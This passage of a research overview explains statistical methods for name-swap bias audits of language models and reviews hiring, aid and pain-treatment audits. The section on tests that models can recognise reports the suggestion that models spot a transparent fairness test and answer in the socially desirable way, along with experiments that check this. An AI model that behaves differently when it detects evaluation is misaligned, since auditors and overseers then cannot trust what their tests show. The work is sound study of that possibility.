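The usual formula for 1,000 independent cases gives a standard error of 0.0045, about a fifth of the correct one. With that formula, a net shift of −0.03 would be 6.6 standard errors from zero and look like very strong evidence of a real shift. With the correct standard error, it is only 1.3 from zero, which is well within chance. Adding more names barely helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 résumés. Using 1,000 different résumés, and giving each of the 50 names to 20 of them, requires the same number of changed inputs and cuts the standard error to 0.005. The McNemar example needed 1,000 different applications for the same reason.

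Miller found the same problem in ordinary tests of language models. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage.

The simplest remedy is to average the shifts from each résumé and analyse the 20 averages. Another is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole résumés at random, with all their shifts, instead of single shifts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this, and its documentation warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent also understates the error. If a test uses only a few names, the names need the same treatment as the résumés.

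Analysing averages makes it obvious when there are too few cases. Young and Matthews use a test that calculates how often the average shifts would look so one-sided if each were equally likely to be positive or negative. Six cases have only 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value, when all six shifts have the same sign, is 2/64, or about 0.03. That result can't remain significant after correction for several comparisons, however many times the tester runs the model on each case.

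### Correcting for many comparisons

If a tester makes 14 independent comparisons and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The three usual corrections differ in how strict they are:

- **Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and applies the result to all of them.
- **Holm** starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/m, where m is the number of comparisons. It compares the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure.
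- **Benjamini–Hochberg** compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest k that passes, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%.

Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30, and the significance level is 0.05. With Bonferroni, only the first is significant, because the p-value must be below 0.05/5, or 0.01. With Holm, the second is also significant, because 0.011 is below 0.05/4, but the third is not, because 0.020 is above 0.05/3. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the first four are significant, because 0.035 is below 0.05 × 4/5. An audit that will lead to an accusation against a named company needs a strict correction, while a search for possible shifts that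 the tester will check again can use Benjamini–Hochberg.

The count has to include every comparison the tester made, not just the ones that look interesting. Grouping the comparisons for correction is partly a matter of judgment. Yang and colleagues corrected their MedPerturb results in groups of 12, one for each measure and model. A single correction for all 120 would have been stricter. The tester should choose the grouping before seeing the results.

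### Showing that a shift is small

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a model treats two groups alike, because a small or noisy test can miss a large effect. To support a claim of equal treatment, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. The tester chooses a margin, the largest shift that would not matter, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within that margin of zero. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a shift above the upper limit and one to rule out a shift below the lower limit.

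Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points either way. Three invented audits might give these results, in percentage points:

| Net shift | Standard error | Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval | Equivalent to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.6 | No | −1.5 to 0.5 | Yes |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | No | −3.0 to 2.0 | Not shown |
| −1.2 | 0.3 | Yes | −1.7 to −0.7 | Yes |

The first two audits found the same nonsignificant shift, but only the first supports the claim that any average effect is small. The third found a real shift that is within the margin.

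Choosing the margin is a value judgment, and a wide margin makes the test easy to pass. For pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, Young and Matthews used a margin of 1 point, half the change that usually matters to a patient with chronic pain. They acknowledge that this is generous for comparing groups, and they also report results for margins of 0.5 and 0.25.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing for Causal Fairness*, build a tolerance into their test. They argue that if a model gave men's photographs a score of 73% and women's 73.5%, nobody would normally call that discrimination, although an ordinary test with enough data would find the difference significant. Their test therefore reports unfairness only if the outputs differ by more than a chosen amount. But it assumes that the model is within the tolerance unless the data show otherwise, so a model can pass because the sample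 was too small. An equivalence test avoids this problem by assuming that the model is outside the tolerance until the data show that it is within it.

An equivalence test on the net shift still checks only the average. In the simulation with opposing effects, the average shift was zero, so the model would have passed a large enough audit even though every case moved by 10 points.

### How many pairs a test needs

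Before running a test, the tester should work out how small a shift it could detect. For n independent pairs whose shifts have a standard deviation of s, the *minimum detectable difference* is

2.80 × s / √n

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. If s is 0.30, a test with 100 pairs can detect a shift of 2.80 × 0.30 / 10 = 0.084, or about 8 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point shift takes (2.80 × 0.30 / 0.02)², or about 1,760 pairs. Showing that a shift is within 2 points of zero takes slightly more, about 1,930 pairs, even if the true shift is exactly zero.

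For yes/no decisions, s is close to the square root of the flip rate. In the loan example, the 9% flip rate gives an s of 0.30, so the 1,000 pairs could detect a shift of about 2.7 points, just below the 3 points observed. MedPerturb has 100 patient descriptions, so its null results for flip rates can't rule out shifts of several points.

The number of pairs a test needs therefore depends heavily on the noise floor. If nearly all the flips are noise, detecting a 2-point shift takes about 490 pairs for a model at the bottom of Bellibatlu and colleagues' range, with a floor of 2.5%, and about 4,650 for one at the top, with a floor of 23.7%. A Bonferroni correction for 14 comparisons raises the 2.80 to about 3.75, which requires 80% more pairs.

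Running each pair several times and averaging the results reduces the noise between runs, but not the variation between cases. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6, so after the first few repeats a tester gains more by adding new cases.

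## What recent audits found and how their design shaped the result

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers who audited language models reached opposite conclusions about the same groups. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight of these audits. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found that models penalised them, and in the other two the direction varied. The choice of model can't fully explain this, because audits disagreed even about GPT-3.5. In a 2024 audit by Nghiem, Prindle and others, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women's names when choosing among job candidates. When the same models set a salary for one candidate at a time, they offered women less than equally qualified men.

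### Rating people one at a time and ranking them side by side

Lukk suspected that the question format was responsible. The test uses 75 handwritten appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real GoFundMe campaigns. Each appeal has eight versions, with names that signal each combination of four races and two sexes, for a total of 600 requests. Fourteen models rated the priority of single requests from 1 to 5, ranked the requests within small bundles, and divided $10,000 among the people in each bundle.

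In the ratings, Black names scored 0.09 points higher than White names, Hispanic names 0.06 higher and Asian names 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian names placed 0.067 positions below White names, equivalent to one request in 15 dropping a single place. Hispanic names placed 0.044 positions below, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black names showed no effect. Only the result for Asian names clearly reversed, and their advantage in the ratings was barely distinguishable from zero. The reason for the person's need mattered far more than the name. When dividing the money, models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people whose own choices had caused it.

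Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 applications in each area with the 40 full names Lukk had used, and sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated each application, made a yes/no decision about it, or ranked it in a group of four. For each area and format, the researchers planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's, which made 36 comparisons in total. None was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

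They mainly tested whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed between rating and ranking. It changed by 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a reversal as small as the one in the aid study. The results for each format are more informative. The table shows how many rating points Black names gained over White ones.

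| Applications | Models | Gain for Black names | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid, original study | 14 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Aid, rerun by Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | 0.19 | −0.13 to 0.54 |
| Hiring | 5 | 0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending | 5 | 0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage | 5 | 0.003 | −0.015 to 0.021 |

The lending result is about three standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.003. With 36 comparisons, a single strong result needs a p-value below 0.0014 to remain significant after correction. Finding no significant difference in any of the 36 is therefore compatible with a slight preference for Black names in hiring and lending ratings, and Vohra and Ravikiran describe the hiring gain as below their threshold, not as zero. The preference would be very small, about 1% of the rating scale's range. It didn't carry over to hiring decisions, where models shortlisted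 Black-named applicants 0.2 percentage points less often (interval −0.5 to +0.2).

The first ranking results for hiring were imprecise, so the researchers added 600 bundles. The gap between Black and White names was then 0.008 positions, and its 90% interval lay within 0.052 positions of zero. This is inside the margin they had set in advance, 0.067 positions, which equals the ranking penalty for Asian names in the aid study. That study found no ranking penalty for Black names, so the most precise test here didn't examine the group that had been penalized. The test could reliably detect only ranking gaps of at least 0.13 positions in lending and 0.23 in triage.

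The researchers planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings to check that their analysis could find them. The analysis estimated planted disparities of 0.25 and 0.50 at 0.19 and 0.48. It estimated disparities of 0.05 and 0.10, which are closer to the sizes in dispute, at 0.03 and 0.08, but with intervals that included zero.

When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original aid requests on their own five models, both effects were in the same direction as before, though neither was significant. This suggests that something about the aid requests matters, but doesn't show what it is. Unlike earlier side-by-side audits, they also allowed ties in the rankings, so their test would miss a preference that a model shows only when it has to put equal applicants in order.

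### Tests that models can recognise

A bundle of identical appeals under different names is easy to recognise as a test for bias. Lukk called such bundles transparent and compared them with disguised ones, in which both the names and the appeals differ. The names rotate so that every group appears equally often with every appeal, so the effect of race can be estimated over many bundles.

With transparent bundles, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception. It split the money equally in only about a third of the bundles that varied race. With disguised bundles, the typical model split the money equally in 2% of cases, and the average gap between White and other names rose from $36 to $121.

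Lukk suggests that models may recognise the test and give the socially desirable answer. Alternatively, an equal split may be correct when the appeals are identical. Models rarely split the money equally between otherwise identical appeals that gave different reasons for the need, which supports the first explanation. But unlike a name, the reason for someone's need is relevant to who should get the money.

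A better control is a detail as irrelevant as a name, such as a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran included this control and a placebo in which the applications differed but all the names came from the same group. In a separate session, they showed each model its own earlier request and asked what the request was for, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open-ended one.

| Bundle | All applicants tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, open question |
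|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, one group (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied otherwise identical applications whether the names or the hobbies differed, so a tie is not evidence that a model is hiding a racial preference. It isn't evidence of fairness either, because the test didn't include unequal applicants, among whom a model might still favour one group. The wording of the question about whether the models recognised the test also changed their answers. When offered "a test of fairness" as an option, models chose it for most placebo bundles, which contained no racial contrast. Answers to the open question suggest that disguising the test worked.

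The rise from $36 to $121 may also be partly noise. Lukk averaged the absolute value of each model's gap, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling. Disguised bundles leave plenty of room for random variation, unlike equal splits, which leave almost none. If race had no effect but each model's gap had a standard error of $100, the average gap would still be about $80. Running the same calculation on placebo bundles would show how much of the $121 appears without any racial contrast.

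### The order of the list and the dealing of names

In the disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or sex was 0.049 standard deviations, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order of applicants so that an effect of position couldn't be mistaken for an effect of race. In an audit that always listed the White applicant first, the same preference for the first applicant would look like racial bias.

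In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between a man's CV and a woman's for the same job, then presented each pair again with the names swapped. With only two candidates, one swap is enough to cancel out a preference for the first position. If the CVs stay in the same order, a model that always picks the first one will choose the man once and the woman once.

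A more serious error appeared when Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions in a part of the experiment that didn't pair every name with every application. With one new wording, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points, far more than any other difference in their hiring ratings. But the applications that happened to carry Black names had already averaged lower under the original wording, at 2.96 compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the new wording changed the gap by −0.01. A new round in which every application carried names from each group equally often gave almost the same result.

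A test can easily give each group different applications by accident. Suppose a program pairs 12 applications with 40 names in rotation, starting each list again when it runs out. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, each application is paired with only 10 of the 40 names, and if the list of names cycles through four races, those 10 all belong to the same race. A tester can catch the problem by comparing the average score of the base inputs assigned to each group before looking at any shifts.

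### Small gaps in AgentFairBench

The applications in that study came from *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark by Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), who also had to withdraw an apparent disparity of their own. They give each profile six names, one each for White, Black and Hispanic men and women. In an early draft, they divided the difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the difference between two runs of the same input. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as substantial disparity.

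However, six random numbers tend to span a wider range than two. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 2.53σ for six draws and 1.13σ for two, so the ratio would be 2.25 even with no disparity. Yes/no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves 10% of applications at random, two runs disagree 18% of the time, while six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

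Their corrected test shuffles the six group labels within each profile and checks whether some groups score higher more consistently than they would by chance. They applied it to 7,909 decisions by three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the models to decide immediately, reason first, imagine a panel discussion or say whether they needed more information. Of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, four showed a significant difference between groups, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. The gaps did not generally grow with more elaborate prompts.

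In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 24 of 48 applications with White men's names (50%) and 31 of 48 with Black women's names (65%). This apparently large gap comes from only 24 profiles, each run twice.

Morla and colleagues consider the direction more reliable than the individual p-values, because White men came last in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 added later. They give a p-value of 0.028 for this (1/6 × 1/6), which is correct only if they had singled out White men in advance. The chance that the same group, whichever it is, comes last in both sets is 1/6. With only five names per group, the test also can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the particular names.

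### Pain treatment

Minority patients in the United States receive less pain treatment than White patients, and Young and Matthews tested whether language models repeat the pattern. They gave models the same cases but varied the patient's race and sex, using four races and two sexes that were either stated directly or signaled by a name. The main study covers 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with some models tested with reasoning both on and off. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. Six of the cases were new and 50 came from Q-Pain, a dataset on which the outputs of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had differed between patient groups.

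None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For pain ratings, the study also provides good evidence that any average differences are small, because the difference in all 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases was equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the researchers couldn't show equivalence for 68 of the 238 comparisons on whether to offer an opioid, or for 120 of those on whether to give the high dose. Showing equivalence for every comparison would require a margin of about 16 points. Some of the equal results are also uninformative, because 9 of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered an opioid to the White man at least 95% of the time, and a model that offers one to nearly every patient can't show much preference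 among them.

Correcting for 1,386 comparisons at once makes it hard to detect an effect confined to one model. The strongest result had a p-value of about 0.0007, but to be significant on its own it needed one below 0.00004. When the researchers corrected within each model and outcome, six differences remained significant, all in favour of Black patients. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The study found no sign that these models generally undertreat minority patients, but it doesn't rule out a preference for Black patients in DeepSeek.

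Two details of the design could have produced misleading results. In a pilot, the case notes included the patient's pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. This left little room for race to change the answer, so the researchers removed the rating. Later, when names were the only cue, Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of this difference came from one of the two White men's names. The average gap was 0.13 points when the reference patient was Greg Baker and 0.01 when he was Todd Walsh.

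The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

An audit can also look for changes in a model's explanation when its diagnosis stays the same. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed the pronouns in medical questions and compared GPT-4.1's reasoning across three sets of 23,000 items. The average similarity was about 0.85, where 1 would mean the same content, and they attribute the less similar cases to the pronouns. They report no comparison between two runs of the same question, so ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the difference.

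### Adding realistic detail to a hiring test

The largest gaps in these audits appeared when researchers made the prompt more like a real employer's. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models IT résumés with names that signalled race and sex, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

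They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was between 6 and 9 points. Across the realistic prompts, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

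The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that version, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description left the gap about the same.

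Another possible explanation is that the added details moved more candidates close to the threshold, where the same shift in log-odds changes more decisions. A log-odds preference of 0.4 for Black names would raise the acceptance rate from 95% to 96.6% under a lenient prompt, but from 50% to 60% under a stricter one. Comparing the log-odds shifts with and without the added details would help show whether the details created a preference or made an existing one more visible.

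Leaving names off résumés didn't remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, and models favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so the models could have been reacting to prestige or something else. The researchers therefore used a separate set of prompts to find a pattern in the open models' internal activity that distinguished Black from White people, and neutralised it. The gap between the colleges shrank, which is good evidence that race was at least part of the reason for it.

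Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed any of this. In one test, changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, discussed earlier, found similar unstated preferences in other models.

The prompts still did not closely match a real hiring process. They usually had no detailed job description, and the real résumés came from a single field. The study does not show how many of the gaps would remain after a recruiter reviewed the results.

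### Opposite gaps that average to zero

A study covering many occupations can find no overall gap even when gender affects the result in most of them. In *Automating inequality?* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, November 2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The researchers assigned the applicant's gender at random. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women did worse in some occupations dominated by men and better in some dominated by women.

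The models wrote these résumés knowing the applicant's gender, so the résumés differed in more than the name. Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could identify the applicant's gender 81% of the time. A gap in scores could therefore come from how a model describes women or from how it evaluates them, and the design separated these two causes. Bot Mutiny also reports that names and explicit statements of gender didn't always produce the same pattern, and that asking for gender-neutral treatment left much of the bias in place.

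Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern with a simpler change. They created more than 14,000 CVs representative of the Mexican labour market and switched only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher for jobs such as truck driver when relabelled as men's, and men's CVs scored higher for nursing and primary school teaching when relabelled as women's. Since nothing else changed, differences in how the CVs were written can't explain these shifts.

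The results don't fully match those from IT. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured women for technical jobs, which are dominated by men, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* reported the same for a software job. The occupational pattern may differ between models, or between the United States and Mexico, or "dominated by men" may be too broad a category to predict which gender a model will favour. The overall averages in the hiring audits above don't show whether the gap differs between occupations, so a tester who wants to know about a particular job has to test that job.

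### Shifts without a consistent direction

Many employers will have a model summarise a résumé for someone else rather than ask it for a decision. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries, with each résumé appearing under eight names. Three sentences in each summary stated facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how well the applicant suited the job. The summaries used "they" and almost never included the name. Changing the name barely affected the factual sentences but sometimes changed the wording of the fourth.

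In a second stage, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma scored applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. For each score, the model read either the original résumé, the complete summary or only the summary's fourth sentence. The table uses the summaries Gemma wrote. The flip rate here is the share of pairs among the eight names in which one version scored at least 6 and the other scored lower than 6.

| What the scoring model read | Scores differed by 2 or more (GPT-4o-mini) | Flip rate (GPT-4o-mini) | Scores differed by 2 or more (Gemma) | Flip rate (Gemma) |
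|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Complete summary | 5.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 10.2% |

Some groups consistently did better than others when the models scored the original résumés. Those consistent differences disappeared or became negligible when the models scored only the fourth sentence, but scores for the same résumé varied more. Comparing group averages would therefore suggest that the summaries had solved the problem, even though more applicants got a different result under a different name.

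Much of the change in wording after a name change is probably ordinary variation between runs. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large change in the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the same name did too. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be about 20%. But large changes were usually more common when the two names were of different races than when they were of the same race, and a same-race swap works much like a neutral edit. Race therefore also seems to affect the wording somewhat, even if it doesn't consistently help one group.

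### Which differences could explain the disagreement

Context is the best-supported explanation, because Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt while keeping the models and résumés the same. Both they and Vohra and Ravikiran found little or no racial gap when they asked for a yes/no decision with a simple prompt, which is where their designs are most alike. However, the studies also used different models and résumés. A direct check would be to add the company descriptions and the top-10% rule to the newer study's hiring applications and run them on the same five models.

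The response format seems to matter less consistently. Asking for reasons removed the gap in one of the realistic hiring tests but not in the more selective one. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but the intervals overlap. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found effects in hiring even though the models reasoned before answering.

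Most of these audits used only names, so a weak cue could explain some of the null results. Tonneau's comparison of cues, described earlier, shows that a different cue can reverse the direction of the shift. But a stronger cue doesn't always produce a larger shift. DeepSeek rated Black men's pain higher than White men's by 0.15 points when Young and Matthews stated the patient's race and by 0.14 when they used names.

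The models themselves also differ. The racial gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 disappeared or reversed in newer models given the same prompts. Training may explain this. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied 29 models and 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They concluded that alignment, the training meant to make models follow human intentions and values, increases the influence of these characteristics. This would fit the frequent preference for Black candidates and women in recent audits, but it doesn't explain why adding a company description makes that preference so much larger.

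The original conflict remains mostly unexplained. The four earlier audits that found bias against minorities all used prompts about one candidate at a time, the format in which the aid study found an advantage for minorities. Lukk nevertheless presents the aid study's ranking penalties as consistent with those audits. One of the four and one of the audits that found the opposite used the same task, rating single job candidates, and some of the same models. Their prompts, names and CVs differed, and nobody can tell from the published averages which of these differences mattered. Finding out would require swapping one element at a time between the two audits, on versions of the models that may no longer be available.

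## When a shift supports a claim of biased decisions

Suppose a tester swaps the names on 1,000 job applications, and the screening model gives lower scores to the versions with names common among Black Americans. This is evidence that the model responds to names. Seven conditions must hold for it to support the stronger claim that the employer's decisions are biased against Black applicants. The table lists these conditions and what the tester can still say when one fails.

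| Condition | Claim that survives if it fails |
|---|---|
| The altered feature carries information about the protected group | The model is sensitive to this name or feature |
| Nothing else relevant to the decision changed | The model prefers one version of the application |
| The changed input could occur | The model's output depends on the attribute, perhaps without affecting any real person |
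| The shift exceeds the effect of neutral edits and has a consistent direction | The decisions are partly arbitrary |
| The shift holds across cues and cases | The model is biased for this cue or this kind of case |
| The tested system is the one in use, and the shift reaches its decisions | The model's scores are biased under the test's settings |
| No accepted reason for using the feature accounts for the shift | The decision depends on the feature |

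### Choosing a change that can show bias

A name can test for racial bias only if it conveys race to the decision-maker. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) gives the example of Maurice and Jerome. Both names are disproportionately African-American, but Bertrand and Mullainathan left them out of their résumé study because the people they surveyed didn't recognise them as African-American.

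Whether a name is recognized as a sign of race matters less when a model makes the decision. A surname table in Wasow and Sen's lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), shows that 75% of people named Jefferson are Black and 19% are White. If a model lowered the score of everyone with that surname, most of the people it hurt would be Black, whether or not it associated the name with race. But if a name is equally common in every group, a lower score shows only that the model is sensitive to that name.

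The edit must also preserve everything else that matters to the decision. If a tester hides an applicant's sex by deleting "captain of the women's chess team", the CV also loses a leadership role. Either change could explain a lower score, so the tester can conclude only that the model scores the original CV higher.

Some changed inputs describe an impossible applicant, such as the female husband in the earlier example. A shift on such a record proves that the output depends on sex for at least one input, which a developer looking for defects would want to know, but it doesn't show that any real applicant gets a different result.

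### From a shift to a biased decision

Repeat runs and paraphrases also change decisions, so a shift supports a claim of bias only if it is larger than the shifts they produce and tends to go one way. If a new name changes decisions in no consistent direction, as the paraphrase did in the earlier loan example, the applicants who lose out can still fairly complain that they were denied a loan because of something irrelevant, but that makes the decision arbitrary rather than biased.

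Results from one set of names or one kind of job may not apply to others, as the audits of dialect and occupation showed. But a narrow claim can still be serious. If a model lowers women's scores for engineering jobs, raising their scores for nursing jobs doesn't help a woman who wants to be an engineer.

Whether a shift in score changes a decision depends on how the organisation uses the score. pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard cut-off for a recommendation is 0.5, but some clients divide the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others sort everyone into five tiers. Suppose a change lowers an applicant's score from 0.72 to 0.66. A client that uses only the 0.5 cut-off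 would still see her as recommended, but she would drop out of the top category at a second client, where that category starts at 0.70. The shift would then support a claim about the second client's decisions but not the first's.

People may also overrule the score. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time if they had fewer applications to read. To make a claim about decisions, a tester needs the employer's own instructions, thresholds and model version, and some evidence of what recruiters do with the output.

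Even a shift that meets all these conditions may have a good reason. A clinic hiring an interpreter for Spanish-speaking patients should score fluent Spanish above fluent French, even though speaking Spanish carries information about ethnicity. The reason must also account for the size of the shift. If the lender in the earlier examples could show from repayment records that living in a listed district justified deducting 4 points, the other 8 of the 12 points would still need explaining. Which reasons are acceptable is a moral question, as it was for resolving variables, and the law has its own rules.

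### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

These tests assume that a tester can change an indicator of a person's race without changing anything else relevant. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) traces the idea to a US employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl cites to support his causal theory of discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

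Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual definition of discrimination is wrong. She objects to the idea of race that counterfactual tests seem to assume, not to the practical problem that nobody can change a person's race for an experiment. Researchers get around that problem by varying the names on résumés. This has an effect similar to the white make-up that the comedian Eddie Murphy wears in the 1984 television sketch behind her title, in which a shop gives him a free newspaper.

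She argues that races are social categories created by slavery, segregation and immigration law. Skin colour and names mark who belongs to a category, but the category itself consists of social relations and meanings. Changing someone's apparent race therefore changes how people interpret the other facts about them.

Suppose a tester gives a Black applicant and a White applicant the same high school diploma. Because segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, an employer may assume that the two diplomas represent different educations. The tester could give the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly White school, or send both applicants to an integrated one, but either choice would suggest something else about the applicants. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present credentials. She makes the same point about sex, noting that nobody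 would call a man and a woman identical candidates because they applied for jobs in identical skirts.

If a tester removed every such association, only the marker would be left. An employer who objected to skin colour without those associations would be like one who objected to freckles. Rejecting people for their freckles is irrational, but there is no special reason to outlaw it, because freckles don't determine where people live or what schooling they get. A test that isolated race in this way would therefore leave out what makes racial discrimination a distinct wrong.

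Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an act, as "brutality" does. Proving that a decision depends on race supplies only part of the description. She cites an expert report from the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions. It estimated that an Asian-American man's chance of admission would rise from 25% to more than 36% if Harvard treated him as White, to more than 75% if Hispanic, and to more than 95% if African-American. She argues that a reader could accept every figure and still have to decide whether the policy wronged him.

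Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at structural causal models. These models assume *modularity*, which means that each equation describes a separate mechanism that a researcher can alter without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to show how this assumption can fail. A diagram might present being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity would imply that if every Catholic went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so replacing it for every Catholic would change the religion.

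Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the causal diagram of the Berkeley admissions data, which treats sex as a trait that causes people to choose certain departments. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so holding the department fixed doesn't isolate an effect of sex alone. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that social categories often may not allow a suitable intervention, in which case there may be no way to tell whether the counterfactual is true.

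The argument is much stronger against some tests than others. The claim that the loan applicant would have scored 68 as a White woman depends on equations for how race affects income and housing, and those equations are modular in the sense that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. The CV software lowers a score by 0.06 when the name changes from Greg Baker to Jamal Jones, and that is true under any theory of race, though the theory matters when the tester calls the drop racial discrimination.

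Kohler-Hausmann accepts résumé experiments as evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade people because most of us already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race. If she is right, a tester can't establish by measurement alone that nothing relevant changed besides race, because what counts as relevant depends partly on what applicants are owed.

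### What the replies secure

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) focus on the race that the decision-maker perceives rather than the applicant's race. In the blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the effect starts when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The applicant's schooling and work history come before that moment, so a researcher can hold them fixed without assuming that race didn't affect them.

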